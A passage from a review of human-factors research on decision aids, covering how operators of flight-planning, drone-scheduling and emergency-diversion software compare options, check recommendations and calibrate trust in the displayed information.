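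In *From Information to Choice*, Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2024) reviewed 88 visualisation tools for decision-making. They found that most show the options and factors well, but few handle the user's preferences, meaning the weight given to each factor. Most also give users limited ways to change what is on the screen.

Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, tested whether a similar plot could help people identify what a planner had optimised for. Ten civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory looked at routes for a robotic vehicle on a map and judged whether the planner had optimised each one for easy movement or for avoiding electronic threats, explosives or all threats. Performance improved by 15.89% on average when a plot of the route's scores appeared beside the map, and nine of the ten people did better.

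The result suggests that operators can infer an aid's priorities from factor scores even when the display does not state them. An operator who sees that the aid put avoiding explosives ahead of keeping radio contact can ask whether that was the right priority. But every participant did 44 trials without the plot and then the same 44 with it, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Participants also had trouble understanding the plot's scale, which measured each route against the shortest one, and the designers later changed it.

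### Left to choose, people asked for more when the aid was weaker

At the end of the 2019 experiment, each participant completed one extra trial with each aid, with no time limit. For every task, they could choose to see one, four or eight options and switch between them. They chose to see a single option only once. With the fuller aid they chose four options more often, and with the narrower aid they chose eight more often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

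The participants knew that one aid was weaker and, without being told to, asked for more information when they used it. In 2002, St. John and colleagues had wanted operators to behave this way. Nine of the 12 participants said they liked being able to change the number of options.

The result shows that people adjusted what they looked at, but not that this led to better choices. The researchers did not report whether participants who switched to eight options with the narrower aid then avoided more detections or scored higher, only how often participants chose each display. In the timed trials, where the researchers did measure scores, eight options had no significant advantage over four.

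Going from four options to eight gives the operator more scores to compare, but does not show more of how the aid calculated them. Showing more options made sense with this aid, because a shortlist that ignored detection might have left out a safe vehicle. But four more lines on the plot would not have helped if the aid had used an old fuel reading.

Checking also took little effort in the extra trials, because participants had no time limit and could switch displays with a click. They switched displays from zero to 33 times per trial, and the number did not differ significantly between the aids. The experiment does not show whether they would still have asked for eight options with only 30 seconds to decide.

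### Charts for looking up and charts for choosing

The display might have performed differently with another kind of chart. Before developing the Vehicle Comparison Tool, some of the same researchers had compared a pie chart with a bar chart for showing the state of a single plan, in *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015). Each slice or bar stood for a factor, its width showed that factor's weight, and colours showed whether the vehicle was on plan, slightly off it or severely off it.

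Twelve employees of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base each answered 192 questions about charts with three, five or seven factors. For example, they had to identify the state of one factor, count the factors with a warning, or decide which of two factors mattered more. They answered 97% of the questions correctly overall, which left little room for accuracy to differ between the charts. They answered significantly faster with bars (p = 0.04). Earlier work had found that people judge lengths better than angles or areas, which would explain the difference in speed.

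Participants generally took longer to read seven factors than three. They took longest to answer questions about the relative weight of two factors, even though reading the chart was their only job. An operator has not necessarily checked the weights just because they are on screen.

The bar chart suited one plan, but a separate chart for each of several plans would have taken up too much space. The laboratory designed a prototype that put all the plans into one chart, with a column for each factor. Wider columns showed factors with more weight, and dashed lines marked thresholds.

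In another experiment in 2015, participants compared three plans. According to *Impact of uncertainty visualizations on multi-criteria decision-making* (Newendorp, 2024), they preferred a single plot of all the plans for comparing them, but separate bar charts or tables for questions about a particular plan. Perelman and colleagues add that the shared plot made comparison on a given factor faster. An operator checking a recommendation has to compare it with the alternatives, then examine it closely.

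*EventColumn* (2026) cites an experiment by Dimara and colleagues in which tables slightly outperformed parallel coordinates and scatterplots on decisions with several factors. But *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes a comparison in which parallel coordinates were the most accurate for reading exact values, though tables were accurate, quick and familiar. The survey adds that critics often call parallel coordinates hard for beginners.

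These findings are not all consistent, partly because the tasks differ. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) gives another example, an eye-tracking study in which people judged which points in a data set were closer together. Scatterplots worked well with two dimensions, but parallel coordinates did significantly better as the number of dimensions rose to eight. Participants tended to look towards the centre of the parallel coordinates plot. If that holds for vehicle plans, a designer should hesitate to put the factor most likely to expose an error on an outside axis, where the invented example puts detection.

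The look-ups in the 2019 experiment suggest what participants missed in the plot. Most participants preferred the method that listed all eight values for one factor, like a column of a table. Only one preferred the method that listed all the values for one vehicle, like a row. Participants could not see both lists at once, so they had to remember numbers as they moved between them. A full table would have shown all 32 numbers together, but the researchers did not test one. The 2002 designers preferred a table to spider graphs, but they based this only on their own ratings.

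### Shortlists, deadlines and plans that don't work

People may want different numbers of options at different stages of a decision. In *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning*, Fouse, Marshall and colleagues (2022) studied software that plans drone launches from commercial ships. Two groups of 11 people used both a table of all the plans and a list with more detail on each plan, in opposite orders. Participants wanted to pick the best two or three plans and then compare those in depth. The table suited the first step and the list suited the second, and several people switched back and forth between them.

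This usability study measured participants' opinions, not the quality of their decisions. Participants also tended to prefer whichever view they used second, which suggests that familiarity affected their answers. Still, their two-step method explains why neither four options nor eight came out ahead in the vehicle experiments. Eight lines help people rule vehicles out, and fewer help them choose among the rest.

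Most experiments skip the first step. The studies that Newendorp reviewed used two to eight options, most commonly two options and four factors on one chart. With two options, researchers can define a right answer and count misuse and disuse much more easily, but they cannot study how an operator narrows down a long list.

There is even less evidence on time pressure. Newendorp found experiments with limits from 30 seconds per decision to two minutes per mission, but none that compared different limits. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* comes close, but it varied how often operators had to consider new plans, not how long they had for each decision. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and worsen overall performance. Poor performance was associated with a lack of agreement among operators on when to accept the software's prompts.

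Small samples limit all these comparisons. An experiment in which 12 people try every display has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, and correcting for many comparisons raises that threshold. Participants clearly responded more slowly with a single option, and two experiments found that display inferior. The lack of a significant difference in score between four and eight options is much weaker evidence that the two are equally good, because the experiments could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either. The tasks also had labels such as "Task 1" and no context, so participants could not use experience to spot a plan that looked wrong.

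Software can now produce far more options than these experiments displayed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise, AI programs generated plans of attack about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of the plans would work. A general quoted in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* estimated that the software took eight seconds to produce ten options and the human operators took 16 minutes to produce theirs. In a later exercise in the series, according to Breaking Defense (2026), at least one AI tool produced more plans than the human teams, in less time and with fewer errors.

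An operator who spent 30 seconds on each of ten plans would need five minutes to check what the software had produced in eight seconds. A parallel coordinates plot would speed up the comparison but might hide the most serious kind of error, a plan that cannot work. If the aircraft cannot carry the weapon, for instance, the plan still has a time, a fuel figure and a detection risk, and its line on the plot may run above all the others.

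## Rerouting flights and scheduling drones: what-if comparison

An operator can make a what-if comparison by proposing an option for the aid to score, or by changing a goal, limit or weight and having the aid plan again. St. John and colleagues included both methods in their 2002 design but did not test them. An earlier experiment with airline pilots had given some idea of how well they work.

### A gap between two storms

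Suppose storms block a flight's planned route. The aid looks for the route that uses the least fuel while staying at least 20 nautical miles from any storm in the forecast. It recommends a route between two storms that uses 14,000 pounds of fuel and passes 22 miles from the nearer one.

The pilot sketches a route west around both storms and has the aid score it. The western route would use 15,200 pounds of fuel and stay 60 miles clear. The pilot now knows that avoiding the gap would take 1,200 more pounds of fuel, which he or she could not have learned from the recommendation alone.

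The pilot could instead raise the minimum distance from 20 miles to 30. The aid would then drop the gap and recommend the western route, showing the pilot that the first recommendation had only just met the limit. Changing a limit also saves work when there are hundreds of possible routes, because the aid searches them for the pilot.

Suppose the storm will be 15 miles closer to the gap than forecast, so the real clearance will be seven miles. If the pilot asks the aid to score the gap route again, it will still report 22 miles, because it uses the same forecast to score routes as to find them. The pilot may mistake this for an independent check.

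To find the error, the pilot needs information from outside the aid's model, such as a second forecast or experience of how storms behave. Software that let the pilot move the storm on the map would at least show how much the recommendation depends on the forecast. Raising the minimum distance would also have avoided the gap, but a pilot who trusts the forecast has little reason to raise it.

### Thirty pilots and four flights

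*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested software called the Flight-Planning Test Bed. A weakness of the software was that it treated weather forecasts as certain when it searched for routes. Pilots could put up to four routes on a map, with the current weather or a forecast for one hour ahead. A second screen listed the altitude, turbulence and other details for each leg of a route, and compared the routes on arrival time, flight time, remaining fuel and distance.

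The software had three versions. In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking navigation points in sequence, and the computer worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time. The on-request version added a search function. Pilots could set the destination and the maximum turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both functions and also suggested a route at the start of each case, based on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

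Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part. They had flown an average of 9,300 commercial hours. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. Training took about half of each three-hour session, and every pilot then handled the same four flights in the same order.

The table gives the number of pilots out of ten. "Explored" means the pilot displayed detailed routes for more than one general direction, such as north and south of a storm.

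| Flight | Pilots who... | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| | explored | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet | went south, the less efficient way | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | explored | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | explored | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
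| | explored | 6 | 5 | 9 |

On the Oakland flight, the computer's suggestions helped. The storm to the south looked smaller, but the southern routes had headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who had only the sketching tool never opened the wind map, so they did not realise this.

The San Antonio flight was the main test of whether pilots would catch bad advice. The automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, which could have grown and merged. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm. A western route was better, and the computer would recommend one if the pilot changed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation.

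Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern suggestion accepted it. Only one of the ten who had to sketch their own routes ended up with the same route. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".

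That is a strong claim to base on four pilots against one. Layton and colleagues did not report a significance test for this result. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30, so if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, and the pilots' spoken comments support their explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

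Pilots with the automatic version did not always follow the computer's suggestions. Nine of the ten took its route on the Portland flight and all ten went the way it suggested on the Oakland flight, where its advice was reasonable, but only four accepted its poor advice on the way to San Antonio. The what-if tools may have helped the other six reject it, but the experiment can't confirm this because every version included sketching, so no pilot received a suggestion without also having a way to explore alternatives.

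Sketching also had drawbacks. One pilot on the San Antonio flight went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route required. Another made six attempts before choosing a route. A pilot with less time might have had to accept one of the earlier attempts.

### What pilots looked at after seeing a suggestion

Layton and colleagues examined what each version led pilots to look at. They considered excessive trust in the computer too shallow an explanation to help a designer.

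The important decision on the Portland flight was whether to turn south towards the destination at one navigation point or stay north of the storm for longer. Pilots who were sketching had to choose the next leg, so they zoomed in on that part of the map. They saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a route that stayed farther from the storm.

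Of the 20 pilots whose software could suggest routes, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national map and decided it was fine, often without displaying the possible legs. They had the same weather data as the others, but judging a complete route did not require them to look closely at the point where the forecast mattered most.

The routes in question were all reasonable on that flight, so the extra caution didn't prevent a mistake. The researchers had not predicted the difference. They had planned to study uncertain forecasts on the San Antonio flight and did not notice that the same issue arose on the flight from Portland. They acknowledged that they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots who used the automatic version.

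On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so failure to explore cannot explain what happened. Several of those who accepted the eastern route first saw the computer's suggestion, then created a western route for comparison. They rejected the western route after finding moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the eastern route.

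Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. A person drops an option because it fails on one factor, without comparing the options on every factor. The turbulence was a real drawback, but a pilot could sometimes fix it. One pilot with the on-request version found moderate turbulence on the same kind of western route, raised the altitude of the affected leg and eventually chose to fly west.

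One pilot who had accepted the computer's suggestion later told the researchers that he would have preferred the western route. The only sketcher to choose the eastern route said the same. People who do the planning themselves can still choose a bad plan. The sketcher had chosen each leg by comparing the points he could fly to next, so he never compared the two whole routes.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) draws on both the pilots and the dispatchers, and concludes that a recommendation given early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor recommendation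 can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

This gives designers a reason to let operators form their own view before they see the aid's. But the experiment with pilots is weak evidence about timing. Pilots with the on-request version could study the weather before asking for a route, and three of them still chose the poor eastern route, compared with four who had the automatic version. The larger difference was between pilots whose software could suggest routes and those who had to sketch everything. These groups differed in how much planning they did, as well as in when they saw a suggestion. A direct test of timing would give every pilot the same suggestion, but show it to half of them only after they had chosen a route.

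Aerospace America describes Flyways, a commercial program that alerts airline dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, such as a small change that would save seven minutes. During a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, so they evidently weren't accepting them automatically. But we can't tell from this figure alone how many of the rejected suggestions were good.

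### Showing the best route in each direction

Layton and colleagues wanted to keep the computer's search function. They argued that both designers and users make mistakes, and that giving people more of the work to keep them involved is too simple a remedy. They mainly proposed that the computer find the best route in each general direction. On the San Antonio flight, for example, it would have shown an eastern and a western route together, and the pilot would have had to examine the weather to choose between them.

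This would help pilots who never think of going west. It might do less for those who had already displayed both routes and rejected the western one because of turbulence. Those pilots would need the display to show all the important differences together, including the risk that the storms beside the eastern route would grow. The researchers also warned that people might fixate on the routes the computer offers and miss a better one.

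Another proposal was for the software to warn pilots, or withhold a suggestion, when a route came too close to a developing storm. Such a warning could catch the error in the San Antonio case because it would account for something the route planner ignored. But if the warning relied on the same forecast and also treated it as certain, it could be wrong in the same way.

Some pilots planned the first part of a flight using the forecast for an hour later, apparently without realising that it wasn't the current weather. The researchers suggested making the difference between current and forecast weather much more obvious, and using animation to help pilots follow the weather along the whole route. They also suggested that a flight crew could review a dispatcher's proposed route, or a dispatcher could review the crew's. The second person may have knowledge that the software lacks, but seeing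 the first person's choice beforehand may influence their judgement.

The researchers thought people should be able to create their own options even if the aid's suggestions improved. On the New Orleans flight, the northern route saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was slowly moving that way. A third of the pilots chose the southern route, mostly for the extra safety margin. Nobody could say objectively which choice was right, so an aid that offered only the shortest route would have served some pilots badly. The experiment did not test any of the proposed changes.

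### Delaying a drone's target

Rerouting one aircraft involves comparing a few complete plans, but when an operator supervises several drones, solving one scheduling conflict may create another. Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, studied displays that project these consequences.

In the simulation, one person supervised four drones. The operator had to arm and fire each drone's weapons at scheduled times, change routes to avoid new threats and assign new targets. If two drones needed attention at once, the operator could ask a simulated commander to delay one of the targets. The commander was more likely to agree to early requests, and the operator learned the length of a delay only when it was granted. A delay could create another conflict later or make a drone late for its next target.

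An earlier version of the simulation highlighted conflicts and recommended which target to delay. Operators who had this help performed worse than those without it. They asked for more than twice as many delays and paid too little attention to their current tasks. Cummings and Brzezinski suggested that the highlighting was too prominent, and that operators couldn't judge the effects of a delay because the display did not show those effects.

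A what-if display called StarVis replaced the recommendation. It showed each drone as a grey rectangle, and a triangle grew out of the rectangle when there was a problem in the next 15 minutes. Triangles on the left stood for late arrivals, and those on the right stood for conflicts. Their position also showed the priority of the targets, and their height showed how many targets were affected. If the operator ticked a target, yellow triangles showed the problems that delaying it might cause.

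One version projected the effects of delaying a target only for the drone assigned to it. The operator could tick a target for each of several drones and compare the results. The other version projected the effects on all four drones and could combine several delays. It showed the schedule more completely, but the operator could not compare alternative solutions to the same conflict side by side.

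Fifteen students and young professionals each used one of the two versions or a control display with only a timeline. Each completed two 30-minute missions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Their scores depended mainly on how many targets they destroyed correctly, with deductions for errors such as firing on friendly forces.

Participants with the single-drone version scored significantly higher than those with the all-drone version (p = 0.004) or with no StarVis display (p = 0.009). The all-drone version was no better than the timeline alone (p = 0.903). Its users had to look for changes across four displays, and some repeatedly ticked and unticked a target to see what had changed, which nobody with the single-drone version did.

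The researchers recommended that displays for urgent decisions focus on local effects. Their result supports this for tasks like theirs, but the all-drone version differed in more than scope, since it also made alternatives harder to compare. A display that covered all four drones and showed two possible delays side by side might have done better.

With only about five people per display, differences in individual ability could also have had a large effect on the results. The researchers said one benefit of the single-drone version was that participants made fewer requests for delays, but the number of requests did not differ significantly between displays. Participants who made more requests tended to score lower (r = −0.58), partly because the scoring deducted points for excessive requests. The single-drone version still had a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted for the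 number of requests.

The researchers measured spare mental capacity by how quickly participants answered chat messages, and StarVis did not noticeably slow their answers. Workload ratings were lower with the single-drone version than with the all-drone version, though the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.052). In the busier mission, situational awareness fell sharply among participants with the all-drone version or no StarVis, but not significantly among those with the single-drone version. The awareness measure included missed targets and flights into threat areas, so it partly overlapped with the performance score.

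The researchers did not measure trust. StarVis didn't recommend a decision, so the experiment measured how well people planned with projections, not whether they could catch wrong advice. The projections depended on the software's model of the schedule. If that model had the wrong speed for a drone, ticking another target would not have exposed the error.

How often operators have to replan also matters. The events in these missions came from the simulated battlefield, but planning software can add to the workload by prompting operators to consider new schedules. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* links rapid replanning to worse performance. The earlier drone simulation suggests this is partly because even a correct prompt about a future conflict can take time away from a target that needs attention now.

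### Letting operators change the planner's goals

Automated planners usually compare schedules with an objective function, a formula that combines several quantities using fixed weights. Designers choose those quantities and weights in advance, so the planner may keep optimizing for the original priorities after the mission changes. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the goals during a mission.

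One operator supervised an uncrewed boat, an armed drone and two drones that searched for targets. The operator identified targets, assigned priorities and approved every missile launch. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify. A tool for comparing schedules also contained the controls for the planner's goals.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) also describes the experiment, which had 30 participants and compared three planners. The first had fixed goals, the second let operators select one goal at a time, and the third let them select any combination of goals, weighted equally. Participants flew one mission with constant rules of engagement, which state when they may attack, and another in which the rules changed.

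For example, a planner whose only goal is to find new targets might send every drone to search and leave known targets untracked. If the operator adds tracking as a second goal, the planner has to divide the drones between the two. The change in the schedule gives the operator some idea of how the planner works. But because the goals had equal weights, operators couldn't specify that tracking mattered three times as much as searching, and they could select only quantities the designers had included.

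The three planners did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. Operators who could combine several goals rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also had better awareness of the situation and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the goals less often than operators who could select only one goal. According to Clare, however, workload did not differ significantly between the planners with adjustable goals and the one with fixed goals.

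Selecting a single goal led to better results on particular tasks, such as finding new targets, but also to some violations of the rules of engagement, including the destruction of a target without permission. The planner could not launch a missile without the operator's approval. Operators with this version had to keep changing the goal, which may have distracted them from the rules.

Higher confidence did not indicate better missions in this experiment. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues that found a sharper contrast. Six people planned drone missions in advance, and in some conditions they could change the weights of five factors: target value, risk, missile use, distance and mission time. They gave the highest ratings to the interface with the most control over the weights and trusted its solutions more. But the plans with the best combination of target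 value and mission time came from an interface that did not let them change the weights.

The participants may have had good reasons for these choices. Their instructions emphasised target value and time, but they said afterwards that they had also considered other factors and decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. A plan that avoided a dangerous area could therefore lose points in the experiment and still be the plan they wanted. Participants had up to 15 minutes to plan, and a single search took 20 to 30 seconds, so the results may not apply to operators who have only seconds to decide.

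## Diverting an aircraft: ranked airports and their risk factors

A flight diverts when it cannot land at its planned destination, or when a failed engine or a passenger's heart attack forces it to land sooner. The pilots then have to choose another airport. The nearest may have a short runway and a strong crosswind, and the one with the best weather may be a long way from a hospital. Pilots currently gather the weather reports, runway data and fuel figures from several tools, which takes time they may not have.

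An automated aid can gather this information and rank the airports. NASA developed one, the Emergency Landing Planner, for damaged aircraft and later built it into a tool for staff on the ground. Researchers tested successive versions with airline pilots, adding more of the planner's reasoning to the display each time.

### How the planner ranks runways

Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, describe the ranking. The planner finds a route to each runway that avoids terrain, hazardous weather and restricted airspace. It then estimates the expected loss of life among passengers, crew and people on the ground, and puts the runway with the lowest estimate first. The estimate covers four kinds of risk:

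- **Route:** how controllable the aircraft is, the distance and time, the complexity of the path and the weather along it
- **Approach:** the weather, the type of instrument approach, the cloud ceiling and visibility, and the population below
- **Runway:** its length and width, the landing speed and the wind
- **Airport:** emergency facilities there and nearby

The first version ran on a small cockpit screen with room only for two-letter codes. For example, "CE" meant the cloud ceiling was close to the minimum for the approach.

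*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) summarises a simulator study by Meuleau and colleagues in which pilots used this version. In very poor weather, the planner generally helped pilots make quicker and better decisions. But many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind, and those who chose a worse option for its long runway tended to crash fatally. Ho and colleagues thought these pilots might have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer.

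### A recommendation the pilots had to accept

Dao and colleagues studied the planner as part of NASA's research on flying large airliners with one pilot instead of two. A person on the ground would help the pilot in an emergency. Thirty-five airline pilots played the person on the ground in scenarios such as a fire in a wheel well. They pressed a button to get a ranked list of airports, and could select each one to see its route on a map and a short explanation.

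The script required the pilots to end up with the planner's first choice, so the experiment could not measure how willingly they accepted it. Dao and colleagues instead asked how many other airports or runways the pilots had considered. More than 80% had checked at least one, and 43% of those had checked only one. The researchers interpreted the small number of alternatives as a sign of trust. They also thought this trust might be well calibrated, because few pilots accepted the first choice unchecked. These interpretations are hard to test, because professional pilots learn to cross-check whether or not they trust an aid.

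On about 60% of trials, the pilots agreed or strongly agreed that the planner had made the emergency easier to handle. On 73% of trials, they said they understood why it had ranked its top airport first, although this understanding may have come more from their own experience than from the display.

Their comments afterwards were less favourable. One had "no clue why the recommendations were picked", and others did not know the criteria or the algorithm. One asked why the planner had passed over the closest airport. That pilot was applying a familiar rule, to land at the nearest suitable airport, while the planner was minimising risk. The pilot needed to see how the nearest airport scored and which factor counted against it, which a list of reasons for the first choice would not have shown.

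### Adding the chance of landing, then the reasons

Ho and colleagues compared three displays. The basic one showed the weather, runway data, airport facilities and a map of the route. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%. The third added separate ratings for the route, approach and runway, with a reason for each, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing. When a first attempt fails, the aircraft usually goes around and tries again, so the remaining 45% was not the chance of a crash.

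Suppose, as a simplified example, that an airport has a 95% chance of success for the route, 95% for the approach and 61% for the runway. If these are independent, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.61, or about 55%. A second airport, with a storm along the route, might have 61% for the route and 95% for each of the others, which also gives about 55%. A pilot who has just heard that the storm is clearing should prefer the second airport, but can't tell this from the overall figures without seeing the separate risks.

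In this experiment, 12 commercial pilots worked through six diversions on slides, with no time limit. They trusted the fullest display significantly more than the basic one, and all 12 preferred it. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, reports a more realistic simulation with three similar displays. Trust again rose as the display showed more information.

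*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the trust ratings from that simulation and found that pilots trusted the planner less with the basic display if they had already used one of the fuller ones. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from losing information they had got used to, and an operator who had only ever seen the basic display might trust the planner more than these pilots did.

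### Pilots checked less when the number looked good

Sadler and colleagues also recorded what twelve airline pilots did at a simulated ground station, where they diverted six aircraft in each of six scenarios under time pressure. The best runway offered at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt for half of the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the other half.

The software logged whether a pilot opened the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation, which the researchers called verification, and whether the pilot looked into any other airport, which they called exploration. The table shows how often each happened.

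| Behaviour | Basic display | Displays with the chance of landing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, low-risk aircraft | About 62% | 28–34% |
| Verification, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Exploration, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Exploration, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

When the display included the chance of landing, pilots did significantly less verification (p = 0.015) and, for low-risk aircraft, significantly less exploration (p = 0.018). Adding reasons made no clear difference to either, although trust was highest with them. The pilots apparently used the chance of landing to decide whether to look further.

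Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to believe the risk estimates but, for high-risk aircraft, did not believe that the planner had found the best airport. Even a pilot who trusts all the estimates equally has more reason to look for alternatives when the recommended runway is risky. If a recommended runway offers a 95% chance of landing, an alternative can add at most five percentage points, compared with up to 45 if it offers 55%.

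But the risk of having to go around is different from the risk that the advice is wrong. If the planner used an old weather report and calculated 95% for a runway with a dangerous crosswind, pilots would be least likely to check that recommendation. These pilots checked more deeply when the planner's own result looked bad, whereas St. John and colleagues had wanted operators to do so when the data or the algorithm were doubtful.

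The simulation could not show whether the reduced checking did any harm, because it contained no wrong advice. By the planner's own risk calculation, no aircraft had a better option than the recommended one. Every check either confirmed the advice or led the pilot away from it, so a pilot who accepted every recommendation without checking it would have made no wrong choices.

Pilots followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the display and the risk. Sadler and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency on agreement (p > 0.10), although they write in their abstract that agreement rose with transparency. Even if the increase was real, the pilots might only have become more willing to agree, whether the advice was right or wrong. For low-risk aircraft, agreement was 79% with the basic display and 95% with one of the fuller displays. If the pilots would have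 accepted 40% of wrong advice with the basic display, and their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) stayed the same, they would have accepted about 72% of it with that fuller display.

### When the planner lacked the pilot's information

Ho and colleagues' earlier experiment did include flawed advice. In three of the six scenarios, the pilots had relevant information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger needed urgent medical care. The planner had no data on the passengers, so its ranking by flight safety did not give the best diversion.

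The pilots ranked the diversions using everything they knew. The display listed the options in random order so that the pilots could not copy the planner's ranking. The researchers then compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's and with a ranking pooled from all the pilots' answers. In the table, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparison | Basic display | With chance of landing | With reasons as well |
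|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, pilot knew more | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pooled ranking, same information | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| With the pooled ranking, pilot knew more | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the pilots knew more than the planner, adding reasons moved their rankings towards the planner's ranking and away from the pooled one. Ho and colleagues suggested that the reasons may have been so convincing that pilots agreed with the planner when they should have disagreed. Even a true statement that the runway is long and the wind is light may draw attention away from whether there is a hospital nearby.

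This is only a tentative warning, because the change in agreement with the planner was not statistically significant. If the trials were evenly spread, each figure is based on only about 12 rankings. The pooled ranking is also a weak standard, since it came from the same 12 people, who disagreed about how much the extra information should count.

The trust ratings do not settle the matter either, because pilots gave them after each pair of scenarios, and a pair could mix good and flawed advice. After every scenario, pilots also rated their confidence that the planner had given them appropriate diversions, and these ratings did not differ significantly between good and flawed advice. Well-calibrated pilots might have been less confident when the planner lacked the key fact, but the pilots may have been rating only whether the list included a suitable airport.

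### Letting the operator set the weights

Dao and colleagues expected the planner to become more transparent if operators could supply some of its inputs. NASA's later version, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, scored airports on risk and several other factors, including fuel, distance and medical facilities, and combined the scores using weights. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a display that let operators see and change those weights.

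When the operator chose the type of event, such as a medical emergency, the software loaded preset weights for the risk factors. A table then compared the recommended airports on each factor, using units such as nautical miles instead of scores. In one example, the software ranked Cheyenne first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport, while Denver was closer to the aircraft but farther from trauma care. An operator who thought arrival time mattered more could raise its weight and run the software again.

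Operators can use adjustable weights to correct a bad ranking, but they can also make a good ranking worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that Cheyenne is 25 minutes away by air and then five minutes by road from the hospital, while Denver is 15 minutes away by air and then 25 by road. The patient would reach the hospital in 30 minutes through Cheyenne or 40 through Denver. With equal weights, the weighted times are 15 for Cheyenne and 20 for Denver, so Cheyenne ranks first. If the operator feels the urgency and gives flight time 70% and road time 30%, the weighted times become 19 and 18, and Denver ranks first. Choosing Denver would add ten minutes to the patient's journey. A display that showed the total time through each airport would have prevented the mistake.

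Four dispatchers and two airline pilots used the ground station with and without the new features, for 50 minutes each, while monitoring up to 30 aircraft and handling about six diversions per session. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the weights 8.33 for usefulness in diversion decisions. They were significantly more confident in their own choices with the new features (7.83 against 6.33, p = 0.01). They were not significantly more willing to rely on the planner without hesitation (5.67 against 5.17), and they were reluctant to let it make diversion decisions for them.

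These are opinions from six people, and the new features also included electronic checklists, so the extra confidence may not come from the weights. Brandt and colleagues did not report here how often operators changed the weights or whether the changes led to better choices of airport. In earlier experiments, the drone planners also gave people more control and confidence without producing better missions.

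### A full airport in Hanover

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked whether an aid should recommend an airport at all. They suspected that a recommendation makes pilots reason backwards, starting from the answer and looking for objections. Their alternative, continuous support, helps pilots assess the surrounding airports during normal flight, so they already have a plan when something goes wrong.

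Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines flew a simulated Airbus A320, eight with each version of the aid. All versions had a map and a table of airports showing weather, runways, flight time and remaining fuel.

- **Table only** gave no further help and was available only in an emergency.
- **Recommendations** ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as recommended.
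- **Continuous support** ran throughout the flight. It highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, but never recommended an airport.
- **The combined version** gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

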